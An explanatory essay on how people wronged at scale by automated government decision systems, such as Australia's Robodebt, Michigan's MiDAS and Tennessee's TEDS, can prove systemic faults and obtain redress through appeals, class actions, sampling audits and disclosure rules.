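# Designing redress for systemic harms caused by AI decision systems

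## How automated decisions harm many people at once, and what counts as a remedy

An AI decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about individual people, such as whether someone gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. Some systems follow fixed rules that people wrote, while others use a model that learned its rules from past data. A single system of either kind may decide hundreds of thousands of cases, so one fault in its design or use can wrong many people in the same way. Harm with a shared cause like this is systemic harm, unlike the scattered mistakes that any office makes. Redress means putting the wrong right by giving back what people lost, paying for the damage, acknowledging it and preventing a repeat.

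Most countries already let a person appeal against an official decision, complain to an ombudsman or go to court. These routes mostly handle one case at a time, so they are poorly suited to correcting a fault in the software. One of the best-documented examples of this problem is from Australia.

### The Robodebt error

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme to recover welfare overpayments that became known as Robodebt. The deployer, the body that used the system to decide about people, was the Department of Human Services. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had declared at the time. If the average was higher,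 the department asked the person for an explanation and raised a debt unless it received one it accepted.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$13,000 in all, and then live on benefits from January to June with no earnings. She truthfully reports zero income for each of those later fortnights. If her employer's return gives the whole financial year as the period of employment, the software divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns her A$500 for every fortnight, so all 13 of her zero-income reports look false. The alleged debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total, when the true figure is nil. The department also added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", here another A$260.

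Averaging is certain to give the right answer only when pay is the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the public inquiry into it, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Whiteford had warned about the error in 2017 and, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that". Victoria Legal Aid challenged averaging in a test case, arguing that a financial year was an "irrelevant and arbitrary period" because the social security statute did not make it relevant.

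In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. On average, the government asserted roughly A$4,070 per person and recovered A$1,970 from each person who paid. These sums are large for someone on benefits but too small to justify an individual lawsuit.

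Automation made the number of Robodebt cases so large. In the inquiry's account, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files for each year's data and made enquiries before deciding that anyone owed money. The new scheme set out to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly with no officer involved. Results from a pilot had already indicated that about 60 per cent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

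Robodebt was rule-based automation, so none of the error came from a model trained on data, and anyone can check the faulty step on paper. Much about the case still applies to learned models. Each person sees only their own letter, while the evidence of a common fault emerges from comparing everyone's letters. The deployer can also treat an estimate as a finding and leave the person to disprove it.

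The department's error was easier to state and undo than a learned model's would be. The department could search its files for debts that rested on averaging and recalculate them from actual earnings. A learned model may turn down too many people from some group, without anyone being able to say for certain which of them a sound model would have accepted. Rerunning the old decisions may not settle which ones were wrong, because training usually involves some randomness, and developers who retrain on the same data can end up with a somewhat different model.

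### Why appeals did not end it

The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, discusses the checks that might have stopped the scheme but didn't. One of these checks was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could reassess a debt and replace the department's decision with its own.

People did appeal, and many won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by an Australian judge, cites the inquiry's count that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in around 114. The inquiry found that those 114 decisions were made without considering the statutory provisions that bore on whether averaging was lawful, as The Canberra Times reported in *Like reading your own obituary*, so they are weaker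 support for the department than they look.

The best-known ruling came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. Carney put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and ruled the same way four more times that year. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the March decision, but it continued to use averaged data.

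It could do so because a tribunal decision settled only the case before it. The first tier sat in private and did not publish its rulings, so applicants could not cite earlier victories. An appeal to the second tier would usually have led to a published decision, which, as Kyrou recounts, the department had an interest in avoiding. A May 2018 recommendation advised against one challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The rulings also did not reliably reach senior officials within the department. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official who ran its internal reviews admitted to the inquiry that she had never read the 2017 decision.

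A test case that could have settled the point for everyone reached the Federal Court. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) described emails in which the department chose to recalculate the applicant's debt from her actual income rather than let the case proceed. Any deployer can do the same. Correcting one claimant's case costs almost nothing compared with the value of the scheme, and it removes a legal challenge that might have ended the scheme.

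Australia has since replaced the tribunal with a new one, which opened in October 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems that show up in its cases. Kyrou, speaking while these rules were still a bill, thought they would have led the tribunal to take on Robodebt by March 2017.

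That may be right about the tribunal but too hopeful about the agencies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that most had no agency-wide approach to improving their decisions in light of tribunal outcomes. It also records that in October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced a review of another class of debts, involving income apportionment. The review would follow the department's own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's decision from that August. Someone with a social security complaint still faces up to three levels of review, one inside the agency and two in the tribunal, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*. Publishing a ruling also does not by itself repay anyone who never appealed.

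### What counts as a remedy

The usual terms for repairing a wrong come from human rights law. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), adopted in December 2005, lists five forms of reparation.

- **Restitution** puts the person back, as far as possible, where they were before the violation. For Robodebt that meant refunds and cancelled debts. The inquiry counted A$746 million repaid and A$1.751 billion written off, slightly less than the court's later figures.
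- **Compensation** is money for damage that one can assess in economic terms. The Principles include mental harm and lost opportunities here, so a refund alone would leave this part undone.
- **Rehabilitation** means medical and psychological care, along with legal and social services.
- **Satisfaction** is the broadest of the five. It takes in ending a continuing violation, establishing the facts and making them public, apologising in a way that accepts responsibility, and penalising those liable.
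- **Guarantees of non-repetition** are changes to laws and institutions that make a repeat less likely. Australia's tribunal reform is one.

The Principles concern gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the law of war, and their preamble disclaims any new legal obligation. Most wrong decisions about a benefit or a loan are far less serious, so a claimant could rarely rely on the text directly. It is more useful as a checklist for finding what a settlement has left out. When Britain's exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and returned to teachers' assessments, students got restitution of the grade, but nobody could restore the opportunities they had lost in the meantime. People wronged by AI decision systems also seldom get psychological support, another item on the checklist.

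The most developed tests of whether a route to redress is good enough come from Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles everyone whose Convention rights are violated to "an effective remedy before a national authority". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), prepared by the Court's registry and not binding on the judges, explains what this requires. The person needs an arguable complaint but does not have to establish the violation first. A competent national authority must be able to deal with the substance of the complaint and grant appropriate relief. The authority need not always be a court, and states have some freedom over the form of the remedy. But the rights must be "practical and effective", so a procedure that exists in law but does not work in practice is not enough.

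Combined with the UN demand that reparation be prompt, this gives a working definition. An effective remedy is accessible in practice, can find the violation, and gives adequate relief within a reasonable time.

Australia is not a party to the Convention, but Robodebt is a useful case for applying the tests. First-tier review met them fairly well for individuals who appealed, because it was free and independent, considered the substance of the case, and could set the debt aside. But it did almost nothing for the 433,000 people affected as a whole. A procedure can therefore meet the tests in individual cases and still fail to remedy systemic harm. The European Court developed pilot judgments for this reason. In these rulings, it orders a state to fix the structural problem behind many similar applications.

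### Where people drop out

Before any of this helps, a wronged person has to learn that a system made a decision about them, understand the decision, challenge it and obtain relief. Losses compound across these four stages. If half the people who reached each stage got through it (a made-up rate for illustration), one in sixteen would obtain a remedy, or about 27,000 of 433,000 people.

The hardest part of seeking redress is often learning that a decision was made. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and the public found out from a research paper in October 2018. Even people who know the outcome may not realize they were wronged. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used hiring software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants under a fixed age rule, but each applicant saw only their own rejection, which looked ordinary.

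People next need to understand the decision, and secrecy can prevent that. Houston's schools rated teachers with a statistical model, and teachers could lose their jobs over a poor rating. Those who suspected an error could not check, because the company that supplied the model treated the algorithm as a trade secret, so they had to sue. The European Union's AI Act now gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. An explanation should help people with their own cases, but they will not learn from it that the same thing happened to thousands of others.

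Challenging an automated decision can also be difficult. Robodebt recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them at the time to keep the evidence. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began withholding money from their payments. A staff whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the automated result against evidence the person had already supplied. When a private company deploys the system, a claimant may first have to work out whether to go to the company's complaints desk, a regulator, an ombudsman or a court, and whether the company or the vendor is to blame.

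Finally, relief usually reaches only the person who asked for it. The exceptions tend to involve an authority that can act without waiting for complaints. For example, Finnish police reported a data breach after they used Clearview AI's facial recognition software, a machine-learning system, to look for possible victims of child abuse. The data protection ombudsman ordered that the victims be told and that Clearview erase their data, without the victims first having to discover the breach.

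### Suing as a group

In litigation, a class action avoids the drop-out problem because a few people sue on behalf of a whole group, and the result binds every member. Australian courts call this a representative proceeding, the people who bring it the applicants, and everyone else group members. In a test case, by contrast, one person sues alone and others hope to benefit from the precedent, while in a European representative action, an approved body such as a consumer association sues for the people affected.

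How someone comes to be in the group matters most. Opt-in proceedings cover only people who join, so each of them must have heard of the case and acted. Opt-out proceedings cover everyone in the group who doesn't leave, so they also reach people who never learned that a system had wronged them. This is a great advantage when individual losses are small. However, a member who has never heard of the case can lose the right to sue separately. Courts try to guard against this through notices to members and review of any settlement. In Australia, the judge asks whether the settlement is fair and reasonable between the two sides, and then whether it is fair among the members.

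The Robodebt class action was opt-out, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that six applicants brought it. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a barristers' note on that judgment, reports a declaration that, with some qualifications, debt decisions were invalid where they had relied solely on averaged tax data. None of the 431 tribunal decisions could settle that for the whole group. The declaration came late, however, as the government had stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the month the case began.

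Group membership was less fixed than the definitions suggest. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia gave 680 members who had objected to the settlement another chance to opt out. When it approved a second, larger settlement in 2026, it let 531 people who had opted out rejoin. Members had to register to be paid from the second settlement.

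## Proving that the fault lies in the system

A group of claimants has to show more than many wrong decisions, because the defendant will argue that any large office makes mistakes. If the claimants can trace the errors to a shared cause, a court has grounds to order a repair that helps everyone affected, instead of correcting only the named claimants' cases.

### Reading the rule, or testing it

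The quickest way to prove that the fault lies in the system is to show that its rule is unsound. Under Robodebt, a debt calculated only by averaging income had no proper basis, even if the amount happened to be right, so the fault could be shown without counting errors.

The same reasoning applies to letters that a deployer generates from a template. *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (Venkatasubban, 2026) describes the letters Florida sent when it ended people's Medicaid, the public health insurance for low-income Americans. Families could not tell from the letters whose coverage was ending or why. A court can conclude this by reading the letters, without working out whether any particular family was still eligible.

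When claimants can't read the rule, they can sometimes test it. One applicant to iTutorGroup, the tutoring company with the age rule, applied again, changing only the date of birth to a later one, and got an interview. Tests like this also work on a learned model, where there may be no line of code that contains the fault. But one pair of applications shows only how the model treats one applicant, so the tester has to try many different kinds of applicants before drawing conclusions about the model as a whole.

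Claimants can also compare outcomes between groups. Suppose a hiring system passes 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The women's pass rate is two-thirds of the men's, and US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large in groups of this size, though with ten men and ten women, a gap of three passes to two could easily be chance. The employer can still reply that the men were better qualified on average, and the claimants would then have to compare men and women with similar qualifications.

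### Michigan re-decides its fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a rule-based system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to find people guilty of benefit fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' records with what employers had reported. If the two didn't match, the agency sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. Someone who did not answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud, which automatically led to large fines and penalties. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the system cost $52 million and that the state later acknowledged no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

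The best evidence against MiDAS came from the agency's review of its own findings. The agency concluded that about 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone were wrong, or some 34,000. It put the error rate at 44 per cent for another 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. The agency re-decided every case, so there was no sampling error, and a defendant can hardly dismiss its own review as biased against it.

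The lack of human involvement may partly explain the gap between 85 and 44 per cent, but staff may also have handled different kinds of case. And 44 per cent is still a terrible rate for findings that a person had looked at, which suggests that the rules or data given to staff were also flawed.

Three men sued the state in 2015, in a case that became *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Much of the litigation was about who could sue and for what. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people had to give notice of a claim within six months of the state taking their money. That ruling reduced the number who could be paid, as the State of Michigan acknowledged in *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). In July 2022 the same court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right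 to due process. The legislature set aside $20 million for a settlement that September, according to MIRS's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022).

A judge gave final approval to the settlement on 29 January 2024. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reported that he congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people they were able to represent within the Supreme Court's limits. About 3,000 people were in this group (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The state announced in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) that it expected to pay them in the first quarter of 2024.

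Roughly 34,000 wrong findings by the computer alone led to a damages settlement for about 3,000 people. The comparison is slightly unfair because one person could have several findings, and the agency had separately reversed findings and returned money. Still, the settlement excluded most of the people wronged, and better evidence about MiDAS would not have revived the claims of those who had missed the deadline.

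### Estimating the error rate from a sample

Few deployers will re-decide tens of thousands of cases, especially during a lawsuit. Re-deciding a random sample costs much less and can be nearly as persuasive.

Suppose a system has made 200,000 decisions. An auditor lists them all, has a computer pick 400 at random, and gives the files to experienced caseworkers. They decide each case afresh, without seeing the original result, and disagree with the system in 60 of them. The estimated error rate is 60 ÷ 400, or 15 per cent. A different 400 files would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much this luck matters:

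√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 15 per cent, from about 11.5 to 18.5 per cent. If an auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. For 200,000 decisions, the interval is equivalent to between 23,000 and 37,000 errors, with a best estimate of 30,000.

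The precision depends on how many files the caseworkers review and hardly at all on how many decisions the system made, so a sample of 400 would be almost as precise for two million decisions. Halving the width of the interval requires reviewing four times as many files, or 1,600.

The interval accounts only for chance in which files were sampled. Suppose the caseworkers catch every real error but also wrongly overturn 5 per cent of the sound decisions. The true error rate would then be about 10.5 per cent, or 21,000 decisions, which is below the bottom of the interval. A bigger sample wouldn't fix this, because the caseworkers would make the same mistakes in it. The defendant's expert will look for problems like this, and for files missing from the list the sample was drawn from. It helps if both sides agree before the review starts on what counts as a wrong decision and who will judge it.

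A high error rate doesn't by itself show that the errors share a cause, so the caseworkers should record why each decision was wrong. If 48 of the 60 errors trace to the same missing data field, that defect affects an estimated 12 per cent of decisions, with an interval of about 8.8 to 15.2 per cent, or 17,600 to 30,400 decisions. This is strong evidence of a systemic fault, and a deployer would struggle to pass it off as ordinary human error.

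But the auditor has identified only 60 of the people who were wronged. Each of the 199,600 people outside the sample has about a 15 per cent chance of having been wronged. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so any one of them would lose on this evidence alone. Paying all 200,000 people would mean paying about 170,000 who were not wronged. The sample can justify an order to repair the system, and a monitor can repeat the sampling later to check the repair, but somebody still has to find the people who were harmed.

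### How the Tennessee plaintiffs proved their case without a sample

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covered about 1.7 million people in April 2023. Since 2019 it has used the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System, or TEDS, which the consulting firm Deloitte designed, built and still maintains. TEDS is a rule-based system that tests each person against dozens of eligibility categories and can decide a case with no human involved.

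In *A.M.C. v. Smith*, filed in 2020, thirty-five children and adults asked for declarations, changes to the system and renewed coverage, but no damages. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022), let them represent a class of people who had lost coverage since March 2019 or would lose it. After a five-day trial in November 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled on 26 August 2024 that TennCare had violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

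The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) traces individual stories to particular defects. Some disabled people qualify for TennCare because they used to receive Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit. TEDS needed an indicator in their files to recognise them, but TennCare did not load some of these indicators properly until April 2023. Michael Hill and Kerry Vaughn both belonged in a category for people whose disability began before they were 22. When TennCare moved their records into TEDS, they ended up in a category with different income rules, and TennCare told both that their income was too high.

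DiJuana Davis's family had the same case number in the old system as another family, so the transfer merged the two. TennCare then wrote to the wrong address, received no reply, and in August 2019 ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She missed an operation that TennCare had already approved. Other people had also ended up in the wrong household, but TennCare could not identify them and relied on them to appeal or reapply. The court could therefore be sure that the defect existed without a list of the people harmed by it.

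TennCare's main defence was that TEDS was designed to check every category, and that any errors came from bad data, a worker's mistake or some other defect. TennCare's *Defendant's Post-Trial Reply Brief* (2024) added that the plaintiffs had not tied their systemic claims to evidence of harm to individuals. Crenshaw was not persuaded. He wrote that TennCare "cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers", and that their errors were TennCare's errors. If other courts follow this holding, claimants would not have to prove whether the code, the data or the clerk was to blame when the deployer ran the whole process. Outsiders can rarely prove this.

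The plaintiffs also had admissions from within TennCare. Until December 2022, its termination letters cited a 95-page compendium of rules instead of the specific rule that applied. More than 179,000 people received one of these letters. Kimberly Hagan, the official with the final say over TEDS's design, admitted at trial that federal law required a specific citation. TennCare had left the problem unfixed for more than three years after finishing its new rules because it thought other changes to the system were more urgent. Unlike an error rate, testimony like this shows that the deployer knew about a fault and chose not to fix it.

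The plaintiffs' expert evidence was much less successful. Peter Blanck, a disability scholar, had studied thousands of pages of records and concluded that TennCare's arrangements for helping disabled people were inadequate. The judge excluded his testimony, partly because he had not drawn a random sample of cases. TennCare's lawyer suggested that Blanck had looked at only four cases, which the plaintiffs had pointed him to because something had gone wrong. If he had drawn four cases at random and found errors in all of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate would have started at about 40 per cent. Four cases chosen because something had gone wrong could show only that errors were possible. The plaintiffs won nothing on five of the 15 issues, including their claims that TennCare lacked a proper system for accommodating disabled people, though the judge said he had "grave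 concerns" about TennCare's commitment to accommodating them.

Between March 2019 and October 2022, people filed 88,604 timely appeals about renewals and lost coverage, and TennCare resolved 74,629 of them, or 84 per cent, in the person's favour without a hearing. This doesn't mean that 84 per cent of all its decisions were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and some probably won because they sent in missing paperwork. Appeals also miss some errors, because many people with a good case never appeal. Journey Cottle's father told TennCare that he had received no notice that her coverage was ending. He found out after she had lost it, when a supplier failed to deliver her diapers.

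A success rate that high is a good reason to draw a proper sample, but it can't replace one. A smaller but more relevant figure was the 5,767 timely appeals that TennCare closed without a hearing, a favourable result or a withdrawal. The court held that TennCare had unlawfully denied people hearings by requiring them to raise a "valid factual dispute".

The plaintiffs won on all this, but the case has not yet ended. The judge sent the two sides to mediation, and in September 2024 he confirmed, in an *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024), that his ruling was not final and that the time to appeal had not started to run. In March 2026, 19 months after the plaintiffs had proved the fault, the Tennessee Justice Center, which represents them, still described the case as ongoing, with appeals possible.

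### Getting hold of the evidence

The Tennessee plaintiffs could question officials under oath and demand internal records before trial, as American courts allow. Many European courts allow much less. EU law now fills part of the gap, though each of the relevant rules covers less than a claimant would like.

People can already use the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Anyone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment*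 (2025). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

If a few hundred customers pass the replies to their access requests to a consumer association, it can look for a pattern, such as out-of-date addresses lowering their scores. But the right of access doesn't entitle anyone to the system's error rate or to a random sample of other people's files, which a claimant needs to prove a systemic fault.

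The AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, is similar, but it also covers some decisions in which a human took part. A person significantly harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article's start date was 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how much effect it has yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rule that defines which systems are high-risk. For some systems, the delay would last until December 2027. A deployer could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until the definition applies.

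The revised Product Liability Directive goes furthest on evidence. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and "product" now includes software and AI. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that courts must also be able to order a defendant to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form. The defendant could therefore have to compile new material instead of handing over large volumes of logs. If a defendant fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

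These rules would have helped few of the people in this section. They apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so they do not cover systems already in use. Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. The directive covers damaged property, lost data and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but it does not cover a wrongly refused benefit or a discriminatory rejection by itself. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with disclosure rules for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

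Vendors object to nearly all of this on the ground that their models are trade secrets. Their concern is reasonable, because a rival could copy a scoring method from a court file, and a fraudster who learns exactly what triggers a check can avoid it. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but not that the company can decide the matter by itself. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (Arthur Cox, 2025), another law firm's briefing, explains that the company must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access. National law can't impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This approach relies heavily on judges and officials, who may not know what to look for in a model.

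Claimants can often prove a fault without access to the vendor's trade secrets. Caseworkers can re-decide 400 files from the facts and the outcomes without seeing any code. Comparing groups or submitting paired applications doesn't require the code either. In the Houston teachers' case, the judge suggested that if a public body's secret algorithm leaves people unable to challenge decisions about their jobs, the court can strike down the policy of using it and leave the vendor's trade secrets intact.

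## Stopping the system and undoing its decisions

When someone suspects a fault, or a court finds one, the deployer still has new cases to decide. It can switch the system off, or keep it running but suspend the consequences of its decisions, such as debt collection or benefit cuts. It can also have staff review each decision, or replace the system. Mistakes will continue in the meantime, and the deployer's choice largely determines who loses money from them.

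### Choosing what to stop

Switching off a system works best when the system only acts against people. If Michigan had switched off its fraud-detection software when complaints began, the state would have missed some real fraud, but the software could not have wrongly flagged more claimants. Many systems also approve applications. Turning off software that approves benefits leaves every applicant waiting, and the office may no longer have enough trained staff to decide cases by hand.

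Human review lets an office keep issuing decisions, but it takes a lot of people. An office that makes 2,000 decisions a week needs about 27 full-time reviewers to spend 30 minutes on each. With five reviewers, it has about five and a half minutes per case, and reviewers working at that pace will mostly accept the computer's answer. Michigan's agency found errors in 44 per cent of fraud findings even when staff had played a part in them. Review is more likely to help if it covers only decisions against people, and if reviewers look at the evidence before seeing the computer's result and have the power to overrule it.

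Suspending the consequences of the system's decisions costs the deployer money, because the deployer keeps paying some people who aren't entitled to payment and may never recover the money. A government can usually afford that better than a family can afford to lose a month's income. Replacing the system removes the fault if the new system works properly, but this can take years, and people need other protection in the meantime.

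### Britain stops child benefit because of flight records

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), should have suspended its own checks instead of people's payments. Between August and October 2025, it stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants because Home Office flight data suggested they had left the country. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, records HMRC's position that staff, not software, made the suspensions. If so, the system was only partly automated. But a data match selected the claimants, and staff stopped their payments before asking them anything.

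The data included people who had booked a flight and never taken it. It also missed the return of anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or across the Irish land border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a family that had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023, cancelled because of a serious illness, and received a letter from HMRC two years later.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and dropped 12 per cent of the matches because the claimant was evidently still working in the UK. When HMRC expanded the scheme, those staff weren't available. HMRC judged the check too complicated for temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process. The match also went back five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the matching had started. People who had travelled to other European countries got a 14-page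 letter with more than 70 questions.

HMRC became aware of the problems around mid-October and began fixing them at the end of the month. It stopped opening new cases and ran a simpler check on the open ones, using payroll records it had held all along. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments without requiring anything from those claimants. Others could confirm by phone that they still lived in the UK, without sending documents. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had finished 76 per cent of the eligible claimants' cases by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December.

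In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), said that HMRC had backdated the restored payments. By late July 2026, it had found about 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people it investigated were eligible. These figures may understate the mistakes, because HMRC may have found some people ineligible only because they didn't reply. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that HMRC treated people who hadn't replied as having left the country. The 17,000 in that headline was too high, and HMRC later corrected it.

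Backdated payments restored the missed benefit but did not cover losses such as overdraft charges. To be compensated for such losses, claimants had to show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. They made up roughly one in 280 of the people whose benefit it had wrongly suspended.

It would have been better for HMRC to ask claimants before suspending their payments. Child benefit for one child was £26.05 a week in 2025–26, or about £104 for four weeks. Suppose 100 suspended claimants have one child each, and 61 are eligible and 39 are not. Suspending first withholds about £6,400 from the eligible families every four weeks. Asking first means paying about £4,100 to the others over the same period, which the state can try to recover. If the match were right 90 per cent of the time, suspending first would withhold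 about £1,000 from eligible families and asking first would pay about £9,400 to the others, so the choice would be harder. Since March 2026 HMRC has checked payroll records first and given people a month to reply before it stops their money.

### Idaho restores the old budgets

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court in Idaho blocked Medicaid cuts that a formula had produced, and the state then spent years trying to replace the formula. The case involved about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who qualified for care in an institution but lived at home or in the community. Medicaid paid for their support, up to a budget that the state's Department of Health and Welfare set each year.

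The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the formula worked. An assessor recorded a person's needs on a form, and software converted the answers into a dollar amount. For one woman, K.C., the formula started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. The result was $30,167.94, before further adjustments for her other answers.

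The department had used statistical software and old case records to build the formula, so it was a very simple model learned from data. The department began with 3,512 records but could use only 733. The rest had faults such as missing assessments and unmatched ID numbers, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The department argued that 733 records were enough for statistical purposes. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors pointed to others nobody had found. One region was also underrepresented among the usable records, a problem that a large sample doesn't fix.

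The claimants said some people's budgets fell by more than half, Courthouse News reported. The department at first refused to disclose its formula, calling the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group whose lawyers brought the case. The claimants sued in 2012. They didn't have to prove the formula wrong to get protection, because the department's notices failed to explain the cuts. The court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party until the case is decided. It restored the claimants' budgets to their level before July 2011 and barred new cuts until the department had a notice the court approved. The court later extended the injunction to everyone in the programme, and an appeal court upheld it in 2015.

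Winmill ruled on the formula itself in March 2016. The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law, and the appeal court had already held that these benefits were property. To decide what process is due, American courts weigh three things, which come from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong, and how much another safeguard would help;
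- what that safeguard would cost the government.

The claimants stood to lose the support that let them live at home. The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to 10 to 15 per cent of people, or about 360 to 540, but the department had never checked. It had also abolished a step in which a human reconsidered the budget. While that step existed, 62 per cent of reconsidered budgets went up. Like the success rate of Tennessee's appeals, this figure doesn't describe all decisions, but it suggests that the step was worth having.

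The remaining appeals were a poor substitute. A claimant had to show a need related to "health and safety", a term nobody had defined, and the department gave no reasons when it refused. It also kept the assessment booklet out of hearings because the publisher owned the copyright. About 39 per cent of participants had no guardian or conservator, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help with appeals. Written standards would have cost little and made hearings quicker. Winmill held that the formula and the appeals process both violated due process.

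He told the department to work out a better formula with the claimants' lawyers and to test it regularly. An official had testified that the department always meant to test the old one but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began. Litigation can have this perverse effect because test results can become evidence against the defendant. A court can avoid it by making regular testing a condition of its interim order.

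The court approved the two sides' settlement in January 2017. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare agreed to build a new tool, with a target of two years. Until it was ready, each person's budget would stay at the highest level they had received since July 2011, according to the department's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

The replacement went badly. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) reports that the department missed the court's June 2022 deadline. The department chose a tool called the SIS-A, but the publisher wouldn't let participants see its manual. In 2023 another judge, Candy Dale, ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process" (quoted by the ACLU of Idaho). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, so the department had to find another tool.

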